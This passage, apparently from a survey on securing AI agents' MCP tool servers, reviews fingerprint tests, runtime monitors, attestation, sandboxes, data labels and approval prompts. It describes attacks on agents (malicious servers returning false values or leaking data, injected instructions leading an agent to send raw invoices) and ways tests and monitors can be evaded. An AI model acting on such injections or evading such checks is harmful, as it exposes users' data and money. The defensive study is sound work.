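The threshold allows for normal variation in the server's answers. At approval, the program sends the same inputs to the trusted server more than once and measures how much the answers differ.

The random sample matters because a dishonest server may answer most inputs correctly. If it answers a share ρ of the stored inputs correctly, its chance of passing m randomly chosen tests is about ρ^m. A server that is right 90% of the time has an 18.5% chance of passing 16 tests, so the host should detect it 81.5% of the time. In a live experiment with roughly this share of correct answers, Chen and colleagues detected the server in 84.4% of trials. They never detected it when they used a fixed set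 of tests that the server already knew.

Test inputs are harder to keep secret when the server is remote. Its operator receives every input when the host records the reference, and may recognise them when the host sends them again. ProbeID does not protect against an operator who learns the tests and adapts to them. Using more inputs and holding some in reserve would only delay this.

### How many tests a host needs

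Chen and colleagues prove that the closest server is the right one with probability at least 1 − δ if

m > (2 / γ²) × ln(2(n + k) / δ)

The symbols mean:

- m is the number of test inputs sent to each server.
- n is the number of tools in the registry, and k is the number of impostors added to it. Together they limit how many candidates the host can face.
- δ is the chance of a wrong choice that the host is willing to accept.
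- γ is the margin, the smallest gap between the average score of any wrong server and that of the right one.
- ln is the natural logarithm.

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality. If a host averages m independent scores between 0 and 1, the chance that the average differs from its true value by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2mε²). With n + k candidates, the chance that at least one average is off by that much is at most 2(n + k)e^(−2mε²). A wrong server's true score is at least γ above the right server's, so the right server has the lowest average if every average is less than γ/2 from its true value. Setting ε = γ/2 and the bound for all candidates equal to δ gives the formula.

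Suppose there are 10 candidates and the host accepts a 5% chance of error. Then 2(n + k)/δ is 400, and its natural logarithm is about 5.99. If wrong servers give completely wrong answers half the time, γ is 0.5 and the host needs 48 tests. If they do so a tenth of the time, γ is 0.1 and the host needs 1,199 tests.

A host that has already chosen a server and only wants to know whether it has changed faces one candidate, which lowers the numbers somewhat:

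| Margin γ | Tests with 10 candidates | Tests with one server |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 48 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 1,199 | 738 |
| 0.01 | 119,830 | 73,778 |

The number of candidates has little effect on how many tests each server needs. At γ = 0.5, the host would need 48 tests per server with 10 candidates and 67 with 100, though it would have to test ten times as many servers. The margin matters far more, because halving it quadruples the number of tests.

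The margin depends partly on how the host scores answers. If one field in ten is wrong in every answer, ProbeID's graded score is 0.1 per test. A host that counts any difference as a complete mismatch would give the same answers a score of 1, and with 10 candidates it would need 12 tests instead of the 1,199 needed with graded scores. Graded scores are especially weak for long answers. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, a single wrong field in a reply with 40 records scored 0.002.

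Exact matching has the opposite weakness, because it counts harmless variation as a mismatch. When the researchers added ten constantly changing fields that the clean-up step didn't recognise, exact matching identified the right tool among four impostors in only 8.3% of cases, compared with 95.0% for the graded score. Exact matching therefore suits calculators and converters, while graded scores suit tools whose answers vary slightly between calls.

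The formula also overestimates the tests needed for a tool that always gives the same answer to the same question, because a single mismatch then shows that something has changed. If one answer in a hundred is wrong, 299 random tests have a 95% chance of including at least one wrong answer, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. That is far fewer than the 73,778 in the table, but the tests could still miss a change that affects only one customer or one rare request.

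All these numbers hold only if the tests can reach the changed behaviour. If they can't, γ is zero and no number of tests is enough.

### An agent that finished its tasks with wrong values

To test how ProbeID would affect an agent, Chen and colleagues used 16 tasks from MCP-Bench, a public benchmark. The tasks relied on four servers, for mathematics, unit conversion, medical calculations and scientific computing. They replaced these with servers that had identical tool descriptions but returned some wrong values, then repeated the agent's calls on the genuine servers to find out which values had been wrong.

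| | Without ProbeID | With ProbeID |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with at least one wrong value | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Calls that returned a wrong value | 93 of 1,476 | 20 of 1,159 |
| Calls refused | 0 | 102 |
| Task success on the benchmark | 100% | 100% |

The benchmark's task success score was 100% in every condition, including the one where 15 of the 16 tasks used wrong values, so it can't show whether ProbeID made the agent's work more accurate. A user who judged the agent by whether it finished its tasks would also have missed the wrong values.

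The share of affected tasks fell by 37.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 12.5 to 62.5. The task counts were the same in all three runs of the experiment, but 16 tasks is a small sample.

ProbeID refused none of the genuine tools in 269 checks, but it needed roughly 500 test calls per check. In the run with genuine servers, it made 135,111 test calls, while the agent made about 1,400 calls of its own. Against the replaced servers, exact matching with at most 32 tests per check did about as well as the graded score, leaving 8 tasks with wrong values, and it used 8,412 test calls instead of 126,428. Chen and colleagues tried this setting after seeing the earlier results and ran it only once, so it still needs a fresh test.

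All 20 remaining wrong values came from two tools with changes that no test exercised. One tool calculated a property of a matrix that the user had stored under a name. The automatically generated tests used names with no stored matrix, so the genuine and replaced servers both responded that the matrix did not exist. The other tool converted several quantities at once. Its complicated input schema yielded only seven different tests, and none used a conversion that had changed.

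A reviewer who understood these tools could have written better tests that stored a matrix before asking about it and tried each type of conversion. Automatic tests save work, but someone should check that they produce real results. In a separate survey of 59 published tools, Chen and colleagues found 35 whose output never varied, including ten that returned an error message for every test.

Rare changes were also hard to catch. In another experiment, the researchers altered the answers to one input in twenty, and ProbeID missed the change on 14 of 22 tools even when it used the full reference.

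### Real tools that changed under fixed versions

The 59 published tools belonged to 16 MCP servers, each pinned to an exact version. Chen and colleagues sent them the same inputs eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed their answers by more than their normal variation:

- Three reported the weather, so their answers were supposed to change.
- One recommended pages from Amazon's cloud documentation. Its distance from the original answers grew from 0.10 after a day to 1.00 by day 55, while its version number stayed the same. The researchers traced this to the online service behind the tool but did not find the cause.
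- Three changed after the researchers reinstalled them at the same versions. These tools used a code library whose version wasn't fixed, and the new installation worded its error messages differently.

This shows that an exact version number doesn't guarantee the same behaviour, even when everyone involved is honest. None of it was evidence of an attack.

The survey also gives a rough idea of how often a host would raise an alarm. Seven of the 59 tools, about 12%, changed in eleven weeks. At that rate, a company with 50 servers and 8.7 tools on each, the average in Shi and colleagues' collection, would have about 50 changed tools to look into every eleven weeks. The estimate is very rough because the researchers chose reputable servers that anyone could use without an account.

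A host would not necessarily notice all of these changes. When Chen and colleagues applied exact matching with at most 32 tests to the final round of answers, it refused only three of the seven changed tools. Three of the four it accepted had just one stored test each. To allow for chance, ProbeID adds this amount to the tool's normal variation when it sets the threshold:

√(ln(2/δ) / 2m)

With one test and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 1.36. Scores can't exceed 1, so the tool would pass even if its only answer were completely different. A host should therefore report such a tool as untested.

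### Learning normal behaviour from early answers

A host can also monitor the answers an agent receives during ordinary work. This needs no extra calls and involves no test questions that a server could detect. But for most real requests the host has no trusted answer to compare with, so it has to check whether a new answer looks like the earlier ones.

In *TrustShiftProbe*, Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) studied servers that answer correctly for a number of calls and then start to misbehave. They wrote 360 tasks in finance, navigation, web browsing and software repositories, and tested six models on them, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They counted an attack as successful if the agent accepted the server's false information and did not warn the user. On average, 69.5% of attacks succeeded.

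In the experiment by Rostamzadeh and colleagues, the models often accepted false results from a server that had been reliable until then. They were much better at resisting requests in the results to reveal secrets. The researchers take their findings as evidence that the reliable phase made the models more trusting. The experiment doesn't establish that, because it didn't compare servers that become unreliable at different times, which they left for later work.

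The researchers' monitor, SHIELD, sits between the agent and the server. It learns what normal answers look like from the first calls of a session and then examines each new answer in up to three stages:

1. Quick checks look for suspicious fields, and for empty answers where earlier ones contained data.
2. Statistical checks look for unusual values, a different number of records, or fields that have appeared or disappeared.
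3. A language model can compare the answer with an earlier one and with the user's request. The main results use only the first two stages.

If SHIELD finds a serious enough problem, it blocks the answer and gives the agent an error message. With SHIELD, the average success rate of the attacks fell from 69.5% to 42.7%. The effect depended on what the server did:

| Change in the server's answers | Attacks that succeeded without SHIELD | With SHIELD |
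|---|---|---|
| Left out rules on handling the data | 90.8% | 43.1% |
| Reversed the meaning of results | 87.9% | 38.3% |
| Changed values gradually | 77.1% | 40.5% |
| Gave genuine data about the wrong company, place or project | 90.6% | 74.0% |
| Withheld the data | 94–100%, depending on the model | 94–100% |

Genuine data about the wrong company is hard to detect because every value is plausible. SHIELD also helped little with software repositories, where the attacks' success rate fell only from 70.0% to 64.7%. Repository answers are long and varied, which makes it harder to establish what is normal.

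The last row of the table covers denial of service, in which the server stops providing what the user needs. SHIELD can detect this, for example when a search that normally returns records comes back empty. But only the server has the missing records, so SHIELD can't recover them and the user's task fails. To prevent that, the host would need a second source of the same data. Detection is still useful because the agent stops with a clear error instead of retrying indefinitely or telling the user that no records exist.

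SHIELD wrongly flagged 7.7% of honest answers, which matters because an agent may make many calls. If the false alarms were independent, a session of 15 honest calls would have about a 70% chance of at least one (1 − 0.923¹⁵ ≈ 0.70). Fewer sessions would be affected if the false alarms cluster on a few tools, as they may. SHIELD may also perform worse against other people's attacks than it did in these tests, because its designers used their own list of attacks to choose the suspicious fields for the first stage.

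A more basic weakness is that SHIELD learns a new baseline in each session, so if a server began giving false answers last week, this week's sessions will treat them as normal. A host could avoid this by keeping a baseline from the time of approval, as ProbeID does. An attacker could also change the answers so slowly that each step looks like normal variation. Comparing new answers with the original baseline as well as with the most recent answers would make this harder.

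### Attestation and replay

Tests and monitoring need no special help from the server's operator, but an operator who cooperates can offer stronger evidence. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, March 2026) describes two ways for an agent's operator to prove that the agent ran the model it was supposed to run.

With *hardware attestation*, a protected part of the processor computes a digest of the program it has loaded and signs the digest with a key built into the hardware. A host can check the signature and compare the digest with that of the program a reviewer approved. For a remote MCP server, this would show which program is running, which a signature on the tool descriptions can't show.

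To make this possible, the operator has to run the server on suitable hardware, let someone review the code, and publish enough detail for the reviewer to build the same program and obtain the same digest. The operator also has to tie the attestation to the host's connection, or the answers could come from a different machine.

Even then, attestation doesn't show whether the program is safe, or whether an outside service it relies on has changed. Zhou points out that attestation also doesn't show whether an agent has acquired new tools, so it can't replace checks of the text.

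With *replay*, the operator records the inputs to a computation, and a verifier later runs it again and compares the outputs. Zhou applies this to the agent's language model. If a share ε of an agent's outputs would fail the comparison, its chance of passing n randomly chosen checks is (1 − ε)ⁿ. A verifier who treats a chance below α as too unlikely can therefore conclude, after n successful checks, that

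ε ≤ 1 − α^(1/n)

If ten checks all succeed, we can be 95% confident (α = 0.05) only that at most about 26% of the outputs would fail. After 100 successful checks with no failures, the limit is about 3%.

Language models complicate the comparison because the same input doesn't always produce the same output. Zhou tested nine models from seven providers and found that the amount of variation differed by a factor of 5.8 between models. The verifier has to tolerate larger differences when a model is less repeatable, which makes it easier for a substituted model to pass.

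Replaying the agent's model does not show what a tool server did. A verifier could replay the server's work too, but the operator would have to provide the program, a record of the calls, and the data as it stood at the time. That is realistic for a unit converter but much less so for a search service whose index changes every minute.

Zhou also proposes a certificate that contains digests of all the tools an agent may use. The digest covers the source code of an open-source tool, but only the public description (name, version and input format) of a closed-source one. The certificate would therefore remain valid if a closed-source tool changed its behaviour but not its description.

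| Method | What a good result shows | What the operator must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Stored tests | The server's answers to the chosen questions still match the approved ones | Normal access, or a safe copy for tools that change data |
| Monitoring | The answers resemble earlier ones | Nothing extra |
| Hardware attestation | A particular program is running | Suitable hardware, reviewable code and signed evidence |
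| Replay | A recorded computation gives the same output again | Recorded inputs, and the model or program with its data |

A company could reasonably ask for attestation from the few suppliers that handle its most sensitive data. For most public servers, tests and monitoring are the only options, since the operators have little reason to do the extra work of providing attestation.

### Hidden actions, stored data and bad references

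*Some harmful actions don't change a server's answers.* If a remote server secretly copied emails, as postmark-mcp did, its answers would still match the reference and SHIELD would detect nothing unusual. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that ProbeID accepts a tool that leaks data while answering correctly. Attestation would at least show that the program had changed, and somebody could then compare the old and new code. Without attestation, the host has to limit what data the server receives.

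*Tools that store or change data are hard to test.* Chen and colleagues showed this with a counter that adds a fixed amount on every call. Because each test changed the total, the genuine counter no longer matched its reference, and ProbeID abstained in all 30 trials. When the researchers started a fresh copy of the server for each set of tests, ProbeID identified the genuine counter every time.

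A host can run this check itself on a server it runs locally. For a remote server, it needs a test version from the operator, who would know which requests are tests and could leave the test version as approved while changing the live one. Testing the live server could mean sending real emails or making real payments. There is also little evidence on how well the check works for tools that take such actions. All of Rostamzadeh and colleagues' tasks involved looking things up, and Chen and colleagues tested tools that store data, but only on their own small servers.

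A legitimate update can look like an attack. If a publisher corrects a mistake in a tax calculator, its new answers will differ from the approved ones. Chen and colleagues tried stricter versions of their test that needed about half as many inputs to catch a replaced server, but the stricter graded test also refused every legitimate update they tried that changed the answers. After a refusal, someone has to decide whether the new answers are right and, if they are, record a new reference. Reviewers can avoid some false alarms by choosing questions whose answers shouldn't change, such as asking a weather server for the temperature on a past date. These questions would not reveal false forecasts, so the host would also need to compare some current answers with another weather service.

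If a server already gives false answers when the reviewer approves it, recording them as the reference is worse than having no reference. ProbeID will treat those answers as correct and reject the server if somebody later fixes it. SHIELD would learn them as normal, and attestation would confirm that the harmful program is still the approved one. Reviewers should check a sample of the reference answers against an independent source before storing them. This takes seconds for a unit conversion, but a private database may have no independent source, in which case the reviewer has to rely on the operator's word.

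## Limiting what an approved tool or skill can do

The host can limit what a server receives even when nobody can verify its operator's claims. A weather server needs the name of a place. If it can't reach the user's files or saved passwords, it can't steal them, even if a reviewer wrongly approved its description or the operator later replaced its code. The host can enforce such a limit without judging the description or the code. However, every limit also blocks some legitimate work or gives somebody another request to approve.

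### Files and destinations

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to remove most of the access that an MCP server running on the user's computer normally has. Each server comes with a manifest that lists the general capabilities it needs, such as reading files or using the network. When the server starts, the user fills in the details, such as one folder and one web address. The server then runs in a container that allows only this access.

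Bühler and colleagues tested AgentBound on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. It stopped eight, including a maps server that secretly switched to another address and a tool that changed its description after approval. It stopped only part of one attack that combined several methods, and the other five got through. In one of those five, a clock tool's description led the agent to redirect a cryptocurrency payment it made with a different, permitted tool.

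The container added roughly 150 to 400 milliseconds when a server started and less than a millisecond to each operation. Writing manifests takes more effort. A program that drafts them from source code matched human reviewers' decisions on 787 of 816 entries (96%), but it got the whole manifest right for only 28 of 48 servers. Most of its mistakes were missing capabilities, which could stop part of a server from working until somebody corrected the manifest.

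Permissions must be narrow to limit a tool effectively. Of 296 popular servers, 83.1% needed outgoing network access and 74.1% needed to read files, so a general permission for either would restrict little. Some sandboxes can't set narrow limits. On Linux, for example, MCP Armor, a sandbox for MCP tools, restricts connections by port number and not by hostname, so a rule meant to allow one website also allows others that use the same port.

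Databases need a different kind of limit, because reads and deletions go to the same address. *MAP* (2026) describes a check outside the MCP server that compares each database command with the types of operation its role allows. A reporting tool could then look up records but not delete them, even if someone had tampered with the server.

Destination lists also have a more basic weakness, because they control where a server connects but not what it sends. For example, postmark-mcp added a blind-copy recipient to each email, and Postmark delivered the copy. A list that permitted only connections to Postmark would not have stopped this.

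### A signed tool that leaked through a permitted destination

*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* tested this weakness with a tool that sends scanned documents to an outside text-recognition service. The tool had a valid signature and worked correctly, but hidden code in it kept documents from earlier calls and added them to a later request to the same service. In the test session, an agent used the tool on personnel, board, finance and public documents, although the service was supposed to see only finance documents.

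The researchers ran the tool under MCPGuard-Dynamic, a program from Meta that restricts the files and addresses MCP tools can use. They tried all seven of its configurations three times each, and the tool leaked confidential documents every time. The program was working as designed, since it doesn't check which documents a request to a permitted address contains. When another tool tried to connect directly to an unlisted address, the four configurations with controls in the operating system's kernel always blocked the connection.

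The researchers then used a language model to write variants of the hidden code for a note-reading tool, and kept the 91 that leaked data when no defence was running. A destination list stopped all 71 that sent data to an outside host and none of the 20 that sent it to a permitted one. The combined rate of 78% is a poor guide to real attacks because it depends on the mix of variants they generated.

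### Labels that follow the data

To prevent such leaks, the host has to know which data each destination may see. It can attach labels to data and give each destination a clearance, which is the set of labels it may receive. An item x may go to a destination d only if

ℓ(x) ⊆ c(d)

Here ℓ(x) is the set of labels on item x, and c(d) is the clearance of destination d. A service cleared only for finance may receive an invoice labelled "finance" but not a salary sheet labelled "hr". It also may not receive a document made from both, because that document has both labels. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) has a similar rule based on ranked security levels, with exceptions only where somebody has explicitly authorised the release.

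The labels have to stay with the data when it changes. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, give the example of an agent that compresses a sensitive file and tries to email the archive to an outsider. Their system, ConLeash, applies the file's label to the archive and blocks the email.

Someone has to assign the labels first. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) presents a labelling system called FIDES and tests it on a benchmark that had no labels, so they had to be inferred. A company would have to label its own documents. Cautious labelling also blocks harmless tasks. For example, a report that contains only the totals of confidential invoices keeps the invoices' label, so someone has to authorise its release.

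Labels can also be wrong when a tool remembers earlier calls. The host can't see inside the tool, so it typically labels each reply according to the data in the current call. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* tested this with CaMeL, a published agent design that uses such labels. The test tool received a private email in one call and repeated it in its reply to the next. CaMeL labelled that reply public and allowed the agent to send it to an untrusted recipient, although it blocked the agent from sending the email directly. The leak happened only because the test setup declared that the tool had no side effects, but a company might well declare the same about a signed tool it trusted.

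### Germline execution

The same researchers propose germline execution, which keeps a tool from combining data that should stay apart:

1. When the user installs a tool, the host checks its signature and starts a clean process, the germline. This process loads the tool's code but never receives user data.
2. For each call, a planning program uses the labels to work out which items each destination may see.
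3. The host makes a fresh copy of the germline for each different set of items and gives the copy only those items. Destinations with different clearances get separate copies.
4. A trusted program called the broker handles all network requests. It sends a request to a destination only from the copy made for that destination.
5. The host deletes the copies after the call. If the tool needs to remember something, the broker stores it with a label and returns it only to copies that may see it.

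Suppose the tool must use a salary sheet to annotate an invoice. The agent is allowed to receive both documents, but the text-recognition service is allowed to receive only the invoice. One copy of the tool receives the invoice and contacts the service. Another receives both documents and returns its result to the agent, but the broker never forwards its requests to the service. The hidden code runs in both copies, but it can't leak the salary sheet to the service because the copy that can contact the service never receives the sheet.

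The researchers ran 51 attacks three times each under germline execution and under several weaker defences. Rows two to four each add a protection to those in the row above.

| Defence | Runs with a detected leak, out of 153 |
|---|---|
| Signature and pinned key | 114 |
| Labels on replies | 108 |
| Limits on files and destinations | 51 |
| Fresh process for every call | 15 |
| Germline execution with one copy holding all the data | 9 |
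| Full germline execution | 0 |

They also detected no leak from any of the 91 generated variants. These results cover only attacks that the researchers made themselves, and they detected leaks by searching for markers they had planted in the documents. Their proof is stronger evidence, because it covers any code a tool might contain. It shows that what a destination receives can't depend on items it may not see, provided that several assumptions hold:

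- A copy can communicate only through the broker. The proof ignores timing, so a tool could still reveal a little information by when it sends its requests.
- The germline contains no user data. The broker checks for ways that data could get in and refuses tools that fail.
- The operating system, the broker, the labels and the signature checks are all correct.
- The names of documents and the other inputs to a call are not secret.
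- A reply may contain anything its sender is allowed to see, so the broker labels it accordingly.

A sixth assumption, about control of clocks and random numbers, is needed only to prove afterwards that a tool tried to leak. The assumption about inputs may be the hardest to meet, because models often write private details, such as the text of an email, directly into a tool call. The host would have to pass these as labelled items instead.

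Calls that needed one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds, and a call with three copies took 97 milliseconds. Four official MCP servers ran under germline execution without code changes and gave the same output in 780 calls, except for the current time. An agent also completed all seven of its test tasks. But a tool that keeps notes only in its own memory would lose them after each call, so its developer would have to use the broker's storage.

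Germline execution might not have stopped postmark-mcp either. Postmark had to receive each email to deliver it, so the copy that contacted Postmark would have had the email and could still have added a recipient. To prevent that, the broker would have to treat every recipient as a separate destination. Germline execution also doesn't block harmful requests that leak nothing, such as a command to delete a file.

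### Asking at the moment of action

A list of allowed tools, like the one in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, stops the agent from calling any other tool, but it has to be updated whenever the agent needs a new one. The list doesn't limit how the agent uses the allowed tools. A file tool that the user approved for reading a project can later read private folders or delete files. Zhu and Wang point out that an agent can also get the same result without using a particular tool, for example by making a payment through a browser instead of the payment tool. Their system, ClosureBound, therefore applies a single limit to the payment, whichever supported method the agent uses.

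With ConLeash, the user approves a boundary instead of a whole tool. The boundary covers what the tool may read, where it may send data, how sensitive the data is, and whether the tool may change or delete anything. If the user allows searches in a sales folder, further searches there need no approval, but a search of the whole home directory triggers a new request.

Li and colleagues replayed 50 real work sessions containing 1,435 tool calls and judged that 291 of the calls crossed a boundary. An "Always Allow" setting for the tool caught none of these. Claude Code's Auto mode, in which a model decides whether a call is risky, caught 6, and ConLeash caught 278. The comparison favours ConLeash because the researchers used ConLeash's definition of a boundary. Many of the crossings may have been harmless, and if each of the 278 had led to an approval request, users would have seen between five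 and six per session on average.

In a separate study with 16 people, ConLeash allowed 41.9% of calls without asking because earlier approvals covered them. Users could also write fixed rules in plain language. ConLeash enforced 45 of 48 correctly but couldn't interpret vague ones such as "don't touch my photos". A language model took 4.7 seconds to classify each call, and checking the call against the rules then took about 8 milliseconds. Li and colleagues also assume that servers are honest. ConLeash checks the agent's request but can't detect what the server does with it.

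Users may approve a harmful request even when the host asks at the right moment. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. After reading injected instructions, the agent copies the raw invoices into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The tool, recipient and filename all look normal, so the user needs to know where the file's contents came from to recognize the problem.

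Hossain and colleagues had 80 people make 12 decisions each, using one of four kinds of approval prompt. Half the requests were unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
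| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of organising that information around the consequence is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the difference between the last two prompts runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 more. Even with the best prompt, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. They might do worse in ordinary use, where unsafe requests are rare and people tire of reviewing approval prompts.

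A program could block some of these actions automatically. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 89.2% of violations. When it blocked every action it classified as unsafe or couldn't trace, the share of unsafe actions carried out by one agent fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, and the agent completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks.

Some users prefer to interrupt an agent when needed rather than approve each action. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users of Claude Code turned on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often. Interrupting can stop a long task that has gone wrong, but it can't undo a payment the agent has already made.

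### Fewer questions for verified skills

In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, Metere (2026) proposes making the need for consent depend on how thoroughly a skill has been verified. Each skill lists the capabilities it needs, such as deleting files in one folder or paying up to a certain amount. The software that runs the agent treats an action as reversible only if it can restore the previous state by itself. For example, it can hold a file change in memory and discard it, but it can't take back an email. Reversible actions go ahead without a request for consent.

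| Verification level | What it means | Irreversible actions that need consent |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Nobody has vouched for the skill's behaviour, even if it has a valid signature | All |
| Declared | A trusted signer has examined the skill and vouches that it stays within its list | Those outside the list |
| Tested | The skill has also passed tests with agents that try to cause damage | Those outside the list |
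| Formal | A machine-checked proof shows that the skill stays within its list | Those outside the list |

An unverified skill for paying invoices would need approval for every payment. At the "declared" level, it could make the payments on its list without approval, but it would need approval to post to a public channel. The operator sets the level before the session starts, and the agent can't raise it. If anyone changes the skill, the skill needs verification again before the next session.

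For tested and formally verified skills, the software also compares its log of approved actions with what actually changed, and ends the session if they differ. Metere tested this comparison in 27,000 simulated runs, most of which contained a deliberate fault, such as a change missing from the log. It made no mistakes, as expected, because the faults were all mismatches of the kind it checks for. Metere acknowledges that it would miss harmful content written to an approved file, or data that an agent read and secretly sent elsewhere.

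The system would ask users fewer questions, so they might read the remaining ones more carefully, but a wrong approval would be more dangerous. If a reviewer approved a malicious payment skill, the agent would no longer ask about the payments the skill was built to misuse. The list would still limit the damage if it named specific recipients and amounts, so reviewers should reject lists broader than the task requires.

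### When the server is remote

The user can't put a remote server in a container or run fresh copies of its code. According to MCP Armor's documentation, there is no local process to restrict, so enforcement is up to the provider. The host can limit only what the agent sends to the server and what the agent does with the replies.

The safest way to protect data from a remote server is not to send it. An agent that books a meeting can send the server the free times in a calendar without the names and notes. If the server needs an access key, the user can issue one that works for a single calendar or only allows reading. These limits still apply if the operator changes the server's code, but they don't protect the data that the server has to receive.

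Sensitivity labels can control where a tool's replies go. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* treats every reply from a remote tool as if it contained the most sensitive data the tool may see. In one test, a remote tool repeated data from earlier calls. Ordinary labels, based only on the current call, let two confidential items reach a public site, while the stricter labels let none through. But the stricter labels also blocked all three public posts that used an honest tool's replies, while the ordinary labels blocked one.

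### Wrong answers

A server can return a false price without breaking any of these limits. Such a server connects only to permitted addresses, receives only the data it needs and leaks nothing. Bühler and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that only change a tool's output, and germline execution would still return the false result from a clean copy. Labels can mark a reply as untrusted and keep it from triggering a payment, but the user would still see the wrong price.

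Limits on actions can reduce the damage. If an agent can spend at most $100 without asking, a false price can't cost the user more than $100 in automatic purchases. Above that amount, the host asks the user, but the request shows the same false price, so the user may approve the purchase. To catch the error, the host would need to check the price against another source before asking.
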